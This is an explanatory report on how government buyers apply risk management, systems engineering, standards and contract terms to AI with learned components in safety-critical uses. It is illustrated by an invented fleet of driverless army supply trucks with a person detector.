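# Risk management and systems engineering for AI bought for safety-critical use

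## What is bought, who answers for it, and what learning changes

When an organization buys dangerous equipment, risk management means finding out how the system could cause death or serious damage, making that less likely, and deciding whether to accept the remaining danger. Systems engineering is the broader discipline of turning a buyer's need into requirements, a design and finally a working system. Engineers developed both disciplines for hardware and hand-written software. Armed forces, hospitals and other public bodies now also apply them to systems with learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data instead of written rules. They do this during acquisition, which is the whole process of specifying, buying, testing, fielding, supporting and retiring a system.

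These buyers' purchases vary widely. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department of Homeland Security licensed face-matching software to check travelers at airports, and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) is acquiring computer vision for reconnaissance units. Some agencies bought a product, such as a copy of a program, but most of the contracts that GAO studied closely were for a service, in which the supplier provides AI outputs continuously. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, received AI it hadn't asked for when the supplier of its software for tracking building and equipment upkeep added a chatbot.

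### What makes a use safety-critical

A wrong answer from that chatbot wastes someone's time, but a similar model could kill someone if it set the wrong dose on an infusion pump. Engineers therefore apply the term safety-critical to a use, whatever the technology. US defense programs take their definition from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E. A function or component is safety-critical if a mishap involving it would fall into the top two of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.

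That definition does not depend on probability, but risk combines the severity of a mishap (the harmful event) with the chance that it will happen. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls are in place. The definition of a safety-critical item also includes parts that exist to prevent harm, if that harm is severe enough.

Consider an invented example. An army buys 40 unmanned supply trucks and drives each of them 500 hours a year for 15 years. On each truck a camera-based person detector, which is a learned component, commands the brakes. A truck meets a person in its path twice an hour, so the fleet has 40,000 encounters a year and 600,000 over its life. The army's target for the detector is at most one miss per 1,000 encounters. One miss in 20 would hit the person if nothing else intervened. The expected number of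 people hit each year is then

40,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 2.

If a detector exactly meets its target of being right 99.9 percent of the time, the army's trucks would still hit two people a year, and 30 over the life of the fleet, unless something else on or around the truck prevents the collision.

### The risk management loop

Engineers deal with a figure like that by repeating a sequence of activities for as long as the system is in use. The Defense Department divides the sequence into eight elements. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, give a slightly different eight in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Both lists cover much the same work: identifying the hazards, assessing their risk, controlling it, verifying the controls, accepting the remaining risk, and monitoring the system in service.

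For the truck, identification would produce at least two entries. In the first, the truck is moving toward a person whom the detector has missed. In the second, a false alarm, the detector reports a person who is not there, the truck brakes hard, and the vehicle behind runs into it. Analysts then assess each entry for severity and probability. For the missed person, the severity is death and the probability, before any other control, is the two strikes a year calculated above.

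Next, the army chooses controls. It might remove the hazard by running the trucks only on roads closed to people, or reduce the risk with a lower speed limit or a second type of sensor. Someone then has to verify that each control exists and works, for instance by timing the brakes on wet gravel. Under the Defense Department's standard, an official with the authority to do so must then accept the residual risk before people face the hazard. A hazard tracking system records each hazard from its initial rating to the official's signature, and both the supplier and the government have access to it.

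Monitoring makes the sequence a loop. Mishap reports and user comments may reveal a new hazard or show that a known one is more likely than previously thought. The revised risk then goes back to the official for a new decision.

### From a need to a tested system

Systems engineers usually draw their process as a V. The left arm descends from the need, through requirements for the whole system, to requirements for each part. At the bottom, engineers build the parts, write the code and train the models. On the way up the right arm, testers compare the parts, and then the whole system, with what the engineers wrote at the same level on the left.

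| Level | Left arm: what engineers write | Right arm: how testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Move supplies without drivers and without harming people | Soldiers operate the trucks on realistic routes |
| Whole truck | The truck shall stop before it reaches a person in its path | Trials of a complete truck on a track |
| Component | The detector shall miss at most one person per 1,000 encounters | Trials of the detector alone on images with known answers |

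Tracing links each lower-level requirement to the higher-level one it serves and to the test that checks it. If the detector's miss rate turns out to be one in 500, engineers can then find every claim about the truck that depended on a rate of one in 1,000.

The right arm involves two kinds of checking, which NASA's *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* distinguishes. Verification shows that a product meets its requirements, down to each "shall" statement. Validation shows that it does what its users need when typical users operate it in the intended environment. A truck can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the people who wrote the detector's requirement pictured adults walking upright, the detector may meet the requirement and still miss a mechanic lying beside a vehicle. NASA's engineers advise validating early, with models and prototypes, while changing direction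 is still affordable. NASA also tells its engineers not to rely on a reused product's record in its original application. If a supplier offers the army a detector that has worked well in warehouses, that record is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on supply routes.

### Who answers for the system

The program office is the buyer's team that runs one acquisition. In US defense, a program manager heads the office, has the responsibility and authority for development, production and support, and answers to superiors for cost, schedule and performance. The supplier builds the system or provides the model. The truck could easily have two suppliers, a vehicle maker and the firm that trained the detector, and the program office might have a contract only with the vehicle maker.

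Several groups share responsibility for testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, separates developmental testing, which checks technical specifications and contractual requirements, from operational testing, in which representative personnel use the system under conditions as close as possible to combat. The two roughly correspond to verification and validation. Independence from the program office matters most in operational testing, which the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees at the Pentagon.

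In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered that office to drop functions that no statute requires and to reduce its civilian staff (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts as a result (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The finding concerns weapons in general, but buyers of learned components depend on test expertise more than most buyers do, for reasons given below.

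The risk acceptance authority is the official who must sign off before people face a residual risk, and which official that is depends on the risk's rating. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the acquisition executive of the military department or agency accepts high risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts medium and low ones. Titles at the program executive officer level are changing. *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the Army planned to replace a dozen program executive offices with six portfolio acquisition executives. By July 2026, the Air Force had put officials with the new title in charge of all 17 of its portfolios.

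Before an official signs to accept a serious or high risk, a user representative of equal rank must also concur. The instruction does not require this for medium or low risks.

This arrangement depends heavily on the probability estimate, which is hard to get right for a learned component. In the Defense Department's matrix, a mishap that could kill is a high risk if analysts call it occasional, serious if they call it remote, and medium if they call it improbable. An optimistic estimate can therefore move the decision from the acquisition executive down to the program manager, who also answers for the schedule, and remove the need for the user's agreement.

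### How a model is trained

A person detector is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a camera image, which is a grid of numbers, and outputs a set of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. The boxes are useless until training has adjusted the weights.

People prepare the examples by drawing a box around every person in many thousands of images. A training program runs an image through the formula, measures how far the output is from the human answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, the program looks for weights *w* that make the average error small:

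L(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ( f(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

Here *n* is the number of images, *x*ᵢ is one image, *y*ᵢ is the set of boxes people drew on it, f(*x*ᵢ; *w*) is the detector's output, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between that output and *y*ᵢ. When further training no longer helps, engineers stop and measure the detector's performance on a testing set of images they kept out of training. GAO notes that the testing set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and representative of the data as a whole.

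Because the program minimizes an average, it tends to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose the person is lying on the road in two of every 1,000 encounters. A detector that misses 40 percent of those people and one in 5,000 of everyone else has an overall miss rate just under one in 1,000, which meets the army's target.

### Which assumptions fail

Safety engineers get part of their assurance, or justified confidence, in ordinary software from reading the code and checking that it implements each written requirement. They cannot check a learned component this way. No one knows how to write a requirement for "person" in terms of pixels, so the specification for each learned component is, as the National Academies committee wrote in 2025, a set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, because no team can collect every image that a camera might produce. Engineers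 have to assume that a person detector behaves smoothly in the gaps between examples, which is a difficult assumption for some learning methods.

Inspecting a detector's code does not help much, because the code is mostly generic arithmetic and would look the same if the training images had contained no people. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in pixel values, but according to the same committee the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

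Test results carry over only to conditions that resemble the test data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would have scored well on any test set in which bears stood in snow. Developers of medical imaging systems often face a related problem when they train a system on patients from a university hospital and it is then used at a hospital that treats, say, military veterans or rural patients. According to a 2023 National Academies report, fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. Engineers can add a novelty detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, but to trust it they must assume that the unfamiliar inputs they tested resemble those it will meet in use, and nobody can check that before deployment.

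A programmer can find and remove a defect in a conventional brake controller, but a learned detector misses some fraction of the objects it should detect. Even if more data lowers that fraction, the truck's designers have to plan for a detector that will sometimes be wrong.

The 2025 and 2023 reports disagree somewhat about how much of the traditional process survives. The 2025 report keeps the V but changes what goes into it. On the left arm, engineers break the operating conditions into scenarios and specify how much data each one needs and how that data must vary. On the right arm, a separate team collects its own data and measures errors in each scenario, which would reveal that the detector misses people lying down. The 2023 report is more critical of the test schedule. The Air Force runs developmental testing, then operational testing, and ends both testing and development when a system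 is declared fully operationally capable. The report concluded that processes divided this clearly were not designed for AI and fail when applied to it. The two positions are compatible if the V describes one version of a model and the program office expects to repeat it for the next.

### Four kinds of change after fielding

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and it can degrade performance even when the model stays the same. The inputs change if the army issues a new camouflage pattern or moves the trucks from desert to snow, because the images no longer look like the training data. The relation changes if the army starts placing human-shaped decoys along its routes, because an outline that used to indicate a person may now be a decoy. In both cases, the miss rate changes while the weights and their documentation remain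 as they were on the day of acceptance.

The usual answer is periodic retraining, in which engineers collect images from the new conditions, label them, train again and release a new version. The 2025 committee considers this "outer loop" a requirement for any system that works in an open world, where new kinds of objects keep turning up. It is also demanding, because the trucks must record suitable data and get it back to where someone can train on it. Retraining can change any of the weights, so a version that copes with snow may do worse in dust. The 2023 paper therefore recommends testing each new model under the old conditions as well as the new ones. Until it runs those tests, the army must choose between a detector with good test evidence for conditions that have passed and a newer, untested one.

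When a detector learns during operation, its changes no longer arrive as a separate release. The weights change as the truck drives, and after some months the army could own 40 different detectors, none of them identical to the one its testers examined. GAO describes AI systems in general, as defined in federal law, as continuously learning from experience. That description is too broad for planning, because a detector with fixed weights learns nothing on the road. A program office needs to know which kind it is buying.

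Buyers have the least say over a change when the supplier replaces the model. Commercial developers continually update their models, and many agencies buy access to a model as a service. The supplier can then put a different model behind the same name and interface for reasons related to its other customers. If the truck's detector were supplied this way, the army might not notice the replacement until the trucks braked differently.

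## Choosing the standards and rules that apply

The purchasing rules and the standards that the army writes into the contract determine whether a supplier must tell the army that it has replaced the truck's detector. No single document covers a truck with a machine-learned person detector, so the program office has to combine several.

Most of the candidate documents come from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. An agency's internal instructions bind its own staff, but they bind a supplier only through the contract. The program office also needs to know what evidence each document requires. Some require evidence that a project followed an orderly process or that a company manages its AI risks, but only a few require evidence that a particular function in a particular product is safe enough.

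### Standards for the engineering process

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, last revised in 2023, is the general standard for systems engineering. It covers agreements between buyer and supplier, the support an organization gives its projects, technical management, and the technical work itself, from analyzing the mission to disposing of the system. It sets out the purpose, outcomes and activities of each process. A supplier that conforms can show that it had a verification process and kept the records. The standard does not set a miss rate for a person detector, because that belongs in the army's own requirements.

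ISO/IEC 5338, published in December 2023, is the companion standard for AI. According to ISO (2023), it modifies the processes in 15288 and in the equivalent software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, and adds some specific to AI. The additions cover acquiring knowledge about the task, preparing data, and continuous validation (checking that a model still works after it enters service). Organizations can use the standard when buying AI systems as well as when developing them. The older standards still apply to the conventional parts of a system. The truck's supplier would therefore follow 5338 for the detector, 12207 for the hand-written brake software and 15288 for the vehicle.

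AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 5338:2023* (2023) shows that ISO/IEC 5338 builds on the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which the 2023 edition had already replaced when 5338 came out. A contract that cites both should name the editions and state which standard prevails if they differ.

### Standards for the organization

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the best-known American framework for AI risk. It is voluntary and groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising version 1.0. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, but the note contains nothing firm that a buyer could cite in a contract.

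ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It gives advice but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Independent auditors certify companies that conform, and suppliers like to include these certificates in their bids.

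Such a certificate does not show that a product is safe. The auditor examines a management system, within a scope that the company itself defines, and samples records to see whether staff follow it. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the risks it has in mind may be to privacy or reputation more than to people on a road. A certified supplier could sell one detector that misses one person in 1,000 and another that misses one in 50. With the second, the army's trucks would hit

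40,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 40

people a year instead of two, and the same certificate would cover both. It still has some value when the army compares bidders, because a certified company should at least have someone responsible for recording problems and acting on them.

### Standards for the safety function

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, such as a truck braking for a person. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it. Engineers first work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, then give the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For functions that have to act more than once a year, level 1 allows a dangerous failure rate between one per million hours and one per 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows a thousandth of that rate.

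The truck's detector is far from the lowest level. It has two encounters an hour and misses one person in 1,000, so it fails about once every 500 hours. Even if the army counts only the misses that would hit someone, the rate is

2 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/10,000 per hour,

or ten times the most that level 1 allows.

This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because IEC 61508 applies those rates to random hardware failures. For software, it lists design and test techniques for each level, because it treats a software fault as a mistake that someone can find and fix. A detector's misses fit neither category well, because no part has worn out and debugging cannot eliminate them. The second edition (2010) gives little guidance on learned components, and its software tables advise against using AI even to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. IEC's committees have been drafting a third edition, so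 here too a contract should state which edition applies.

ISO and IEC addressed part of this gap in January 2024 by publishing the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report covers three arrangements, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). AI can be part of the safety function, as when the detector commands the brakes. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, for example a simple radar that stops the truck whatever the detector reports. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function. The radar arrangement appeals to a buyer because IEC 61508 fits a conventional radar and brake controller much better than it fits the detector.

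The report also sorts AI technologies into three groups. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. For the second, engineers can identify extra methods that would fill the gaps in those standards, and for the third they cannot. The supplier would have to argue that its detector belongs in the second group and say which extra methods it used. However, a technical report contains no requirements, so there is nothing in it to conform to.

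Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should change that because it is a technical specification, a type of document that can set requirements. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. A buyer can use the drafts as a checklist but would be unwise to write them into a contract while the text may still change.

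Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in series-production road vehicles and draws on two older standards. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that have no fault but still aren't good enough, such as a camera that loses a pedestrian in low sun. Most of the detector's misses would fall under ISO 21448. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from hazards to the whole vehicle, set requirements for the data, test the component, build an argument that it is safe enough and monitor it after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must eventually convert into a full standard or withdraw.

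### US defense instructions

US defense programs follow the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which offers six pathways: urgent needs, rapid prototyping and fielding (the "middle tier"), major capabilities, software, business systems, and services. Each pathway has its own instruction, and other instructions, on subjects such as engineering and testing, apply across pathways. The program office must follow both kinds.

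The standards and rules also change often. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the defense acquisition workforce, lists an April 2026 change to the framework's main instruction. It also records that in January 2026 a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, the system through which the services had set requirements for new equipment. A program office working from a 2025 handbook could be preparing documents for the old process.

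In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Anyone searching for the applicable rules should therefore use both terms.

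### High-impact uses at civilian agencies

Civilian agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addressed to all executive agencies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect health, safety or civil rights, among other things. Some uses count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. These include the medical functions of medical devices and the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure people. OMB still relies on this definition and, in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), tells agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

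*Memo 25-21* (2025) sets minimum practices for agencies using AI, which are reproduced in the policy database AGORA. Before deployment, an agency must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the service and study the outputs, or send the supplier test data and collect the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment. Someone who took no part in development reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where practicable, include a fail-safe.

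Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer approves them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. A two-truck pilot on a public road could injure someone as easily as a full program could, so a careful buyer would use the exemption sparingly.

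M-25-21 sets no acceptable failure rate. An agency could meet every requirement in it and still accept a detector that misses one person in 50, if an official signed for it.

The memorandum also leaves out AI that forms part of a national security system. US law defines such systems to include those integral to a weapon and those critical to the direct fulfillment of military missions, but not routine business applications such as logistics. For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a newer presidential memorandum, from June 2026, pressed these agencies to adopt AI faster and form deeper partnerships with AI companies.

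### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds suppliers directly. It excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A product sold for both military and civilian use does not qualify for the exclusion.

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Motor vehicles and aircraft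 mostly remain under their own legislation.

A European hospital that signs a contract in early 2027 for a diagnostic device could therefore receive it before the Act's high-risk duties apply. Until then, the hospital has to rely on medical device law and any requirements it writes into the contract.

### A paper trial of the software pathway

Most of these AI-specific rules don't cover defense programs, so it matters whether the Defense Department's own instructions make up for their absence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the department's software pathway. The pathway begins with a planning phase, in which the program office writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. Repeated cycles of development and release follow. Because studying real programs would have taken years and required access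 to internal papers, Lugo and Davis invented two programs and traced both through the planning phase.

The first program combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on computers near the front line that have unreliable connections. The second uses fixed rules to calculate fuel-efficient flight plans from weather, airspace and aircraft data. Both follow the same pathway, so if the guidance works well for the flight planner and badly for the targeting program, the likely cause is the AI rather than general vagueness in the pathway.

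Lugo and Davis examined each program for five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. For each concern, they identified the plans that the office must write and searched about 20 policy documents, as they stood in November 2025, for what those plans must contain. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, role, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if a relevant document existed but was too general to manage the risk consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

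For the targeting program, only testing was explicit. Core instructions require a test strategy, and guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office explains how to set statistical performance criteria and measure performance across the operating envelope, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The other four concerns were partial:

- **Data.** The office must protect its data and plan for the rights to use it. Nothing clearly requires it to record where training data came from, set a quality threshold for labels or keep track of dataset versions. It might field a first model and later find that it cannot retrain it.
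- **Traceability.** Security guidance is strong, but no required document links each release to the data, training settings and weights behind it. After a bad recommendation, investigators might be unable to tell poisoned data from a software attack.
- **Lifecycle management.** OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, supports contract terms for monitoring and updates. The office still has no standard for detecting drift or for deciding when to retrain or re-authorize a model.
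- **Human oversight.** The department has published extensive principles, but no fixed step in the pathway checks that an operator can actually override the system.

None of the five was absent, and the same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner on all of them.

The line between explicit and partial ratings is less firm than it looks. Testing got its rating only because the researchers counted supplementary guidance. Program offices that don't know about that guidance may fall back on tests designed for conventional software. Lifecycle management may deserve a lower rating, because its current one is based partly on M-25-22. That memorandum, like M-25-21, does not cover national security systems, which would almost certainly include a targeting program.

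Lugo and Davis acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The author with experience in defense acquisition did all the coding alone, so we don't know whether a second expert would have agreed. The trial covered only planning and looked at no real contracts or results. They also warn that the findings may apply less well to autonomous systems that differ from their targeting program, in which a human makes the final decision. The truck brakes without human approval, but the gaps in data records, traceability and retraining triggers don't depend on who makes the decision, so they probably affect the truck too.

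Lugo and Davis propose adding a branch for AI to the software pathway, alongside the existing ones for applications and embedded software. The data strategy would gain an annex on training and evaluation data. The support strategy would have to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorization. Programs would have to have plans for human oversight and keep records linking data to model weights. The department would also collect lessons from programs at set review points, so that offices learn of one another's solutions.

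Nobody has tried a mandatory annex yet, and a program office could fill one with empty phrases. The argument for requiring one is that offices can already add all these controls, but only if they know to ask for them. Offices that don't know are more likely to depend on the contractor's approach.

### The rule set for the truck

The army does not have to wait for that reform. It can buy the vehicle through the middle tier or the major capability pathway and manage the driving software under the embedded branch of the software pathway. It should add the missing items to its own plans: records of the training data, a link from each release to its data and weights, and the conditions that trigger retraining and re-authorization.

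M-25-21 requires an early decision on whether the trucks are exempt. Trucks that carry ammunition to combat units probably are, because they are critical to a military mission, but trucks that move furniture around a base look more like routine logistics, which would make their movement high-impact. The program office should get a written ruling from the department's lawyers before it plans any tests. It would lose little by following the memo's minimum practices even if the trucks are exempt, since defense rules already require testing and a signature to accept the risk.

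| Document | What someone has to show | Status in December 2026 | Use for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | The project followed defined engineering processes | 2023 edition | Contract requirement for the vehicle |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The same for a learned component | Published 2023 | Contract requirement for the detector |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 23894 | Nothing; both advise | NIST is revising its framework | Reading for the program office |
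| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages its AI risks | Published 2023; companies can be certified | Minor factor in choosing a supplier |
| IEC 61508 | A safety function fails rarely enough | Second edition 2010; third in drafting | Contract requirement for a conventional backup brake |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing; it advises | Published 2024; successor in draft | Checklist for combining the detector and the backup |
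| ISO/PAS 8800 | A learned component in a road vehicle is safe enough | Provisional, 2024 | Contract requirement for the detector, adapted to military routes |
| Defense acquisition instructions | The program has the required plans, reviews and signatures | Main instruction changed April 2026 | Binding on the program office |
| M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment and signed acceptance | In force since 2025 | Binding unless the truck is part of a national security system |
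| EU AI Act | High-risk systems meet the law's requirements | High-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Does not apply to a purely military truck |

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing the most important question, whether the detector is safe enough on this truck. But it was written for road vehicles, and the army's routes may include tracks with no lanes, signs or curbs. The contract therefore has to state which parts of the standard apply and what replaces the rest.

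The army should also avoid using several risk scales at once. Its hazard analysis will follow MIL-STD-882E, which combines severity and probability into risk levels. These levels determine who signs for each risk. If the maker of the backup brake already holds an IEC 61508 certificate, the army can use the certificate as evidence in that analysis instead of starting a second analysis. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, can then help the supplier organize the evidence into a single argument.

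## Writing the requirements and the contract

The contract has to require the supplier to provide evidence as well as comply with standards. Otherwise, the supplier decides after signing whether to hand over training data and test results or warn the army about a new version. The army can still ask for these later, but only the supplier can provide them, so it sets the price.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were short of time, so they used an existing contract to acquire a generative AI tool that helps communities plan for natural disasters. The contract did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after award. In another FEMA project, a model assessed building damage from aerial images, but officials could not share its outputs with other federal and state agencies because they had not obtained the rights at award.

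Both cases come from GAO's April 2026 review. Its auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. They analyzed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They picked the acquisitions for variety, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The accounts of what went wrong come mainly from the buyers.

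### Whether to buy a learned component

A program office should describe its problem before it looks at solutions, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Acquisition Guidebook* (2022). The DAF/MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the guidebook for program managers. One technique it suggests is to keep asking why. For example, the army wants a person detector because the truck must not hit people. The truck can't just stop for every obstacle because it would hardly move on a track lined with tall grass.

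Whether the truck needs a learned component depends on the route. On a fenced depot road, a radar with fixed rules could stop the truck for anything solid, and the army could avoid most of the extra evidence that a learned component requires. On supply routes, the truck has to tell a person from a bush, which takes a learned component.

Veterans Affairs officials compared one system with existing solutions only after they had acquired it. The system searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing solutions enough to justify its cost.

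The army can make the comparison before it commits itself. Officials on Maven, a defense program that finds potential targets in imagery, awarded small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before making larger purchases. The 2022 guidebook suggests giving bidders a representative dataset and asking for a model's results within weeks. The army could run a similar trial and include a conventional radar.

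### The operating envelope as a contract term

FEMA officials found that their damage model was poor at distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected more errors on imagery from regions unlike those in its training data. If a contract names the regions and building types the model must handle, a model with such weaknesses fails to meet the contract.

For the truck, the envelope might read:

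- **Routes:** paved roads, gravel roads and marked tracks, in temperate and desert terrain.
- **Light:** day, dusk, and night with headlights on.
- **Weather:** rain and dust, with visibility of at least 50 meters. No snow.
- **Speed:** up to 30 kilometers an hour.
- **People:** adults and children who are standing, walking, crouching or lying down, in uniform or civilian clothes, in full view or partly hidden.

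Each limit has to be checkable while the truck is driving. A sensor can check for 50 meters of visibility, but "good visibility" is a matter of opinion. The contract also has to specify what the truck does at the edge of the envelope, such as stop and call an operator. The Defense Department's test manual for AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), has testers evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected envelope.

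The supplier has a reason to keep the operating envelope narrow, because the trucks then have to pass tests in fewer conditions. But if the envelope excludes dust and the trucks have to park whenever it blows, soldiers will be tempted to override the limit. If the envelope is too broad, the army pays for data from conditions its trucks will never operate in. The army might leave snow out for now and ask bidders to price it as an option while they are still competing.

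### The truck's requirement, written badly and well

A hurried program office might write:

> The system shall use AI to detect people with 99.9 percent accuracy in all weather.

"Accuracy" is the worst word here. The test manual defines it as the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct over a dataset. The truck meets two people an hour. If each is in the camera's view for five seconds, a detector that never reported anyone would still be right for 3,590 of every 3,600 seconds, or 99.7 percent of the time. A better measure is recall, the share of the people present that the detector finds. The miss rate is the share it doesn't find.

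The draft also sets only an average, which the earlier detector meets although it misses 40 percent of people lying on the road. Over a year the fleet meets 80 people lying down and misses 32 of them. It meets 39,920 others and misses eight. Most of the misses therefore fall on people who cannot step aside. The estimate that one miss in 20 ends in a collision is too low for them. If the truck hits half of those it misses, the expected number of people hit each year is

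32 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/20 = 16.4,

and not the two that the average suggested.

The other words cause trouble too. "Use AI" rules out a simpler design, and "all weather" is impossible to test. "Detect" has no deadline, although a detection at two meters helps nobody. At 30 kilometers an hour the truck covers 8.3 meters a second. If the detector and brakes take half a second to respond and the truck then slows by 3 meters per second every second on wet gravel, it needs

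8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 3) ≈ 16 meters

to stop. Finally, the draft says nothing about false alarms or about who measures the result. A better version would be:

> 1. Inside the operating envelope in Annex A, the truck shall command full braking for a person in its path before it is within 20 meters of that person. If the person first appears closer than that, the truck shall command full braking within 0.3 seconds.
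> 2. Any failure to meet item 1 is a miss. The truck shall miss at most one person in 1,000 over the mix of encounters in Annex B, and at most one in 500 in each condition listed there, including people lying down, people at night and people partly hidden.
> 3. The truck shall brake for a person who is not there at most once in 100 hours of driving.
> 4. Outside the operating envelope, the truck shall stop and alert an operator.
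> 5. The army will test compliance with items 1 to 4 using encounters and images the supplier has not seen, before acceptance and before any new version enters service.

Under item 2, the fleet would miss a person lying down about once in six years, compared with 32 times a year for the earlier detector. Item 3 still permits 200 false stops a year across the fleet, so the army has to decide whether the vehicles behind can cope with that many. Each condition in Annex B also needs its own sample of test encounters, which limits how many conditions the army can list.

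The 2022 guidebook generally prefers open-ended problem descriptions to precise requirements for AI, because nobody can describe the work exactly in advance. But Maven shows the risk of staying open-ended for too long. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. The army could use an open problem statement to attract prototypes, then include the five items above in the contract for the 40 trucks.

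### A product or a service

GAO found that buying AI as a service can often be better, because models need continuing assessment. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in its sample said the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

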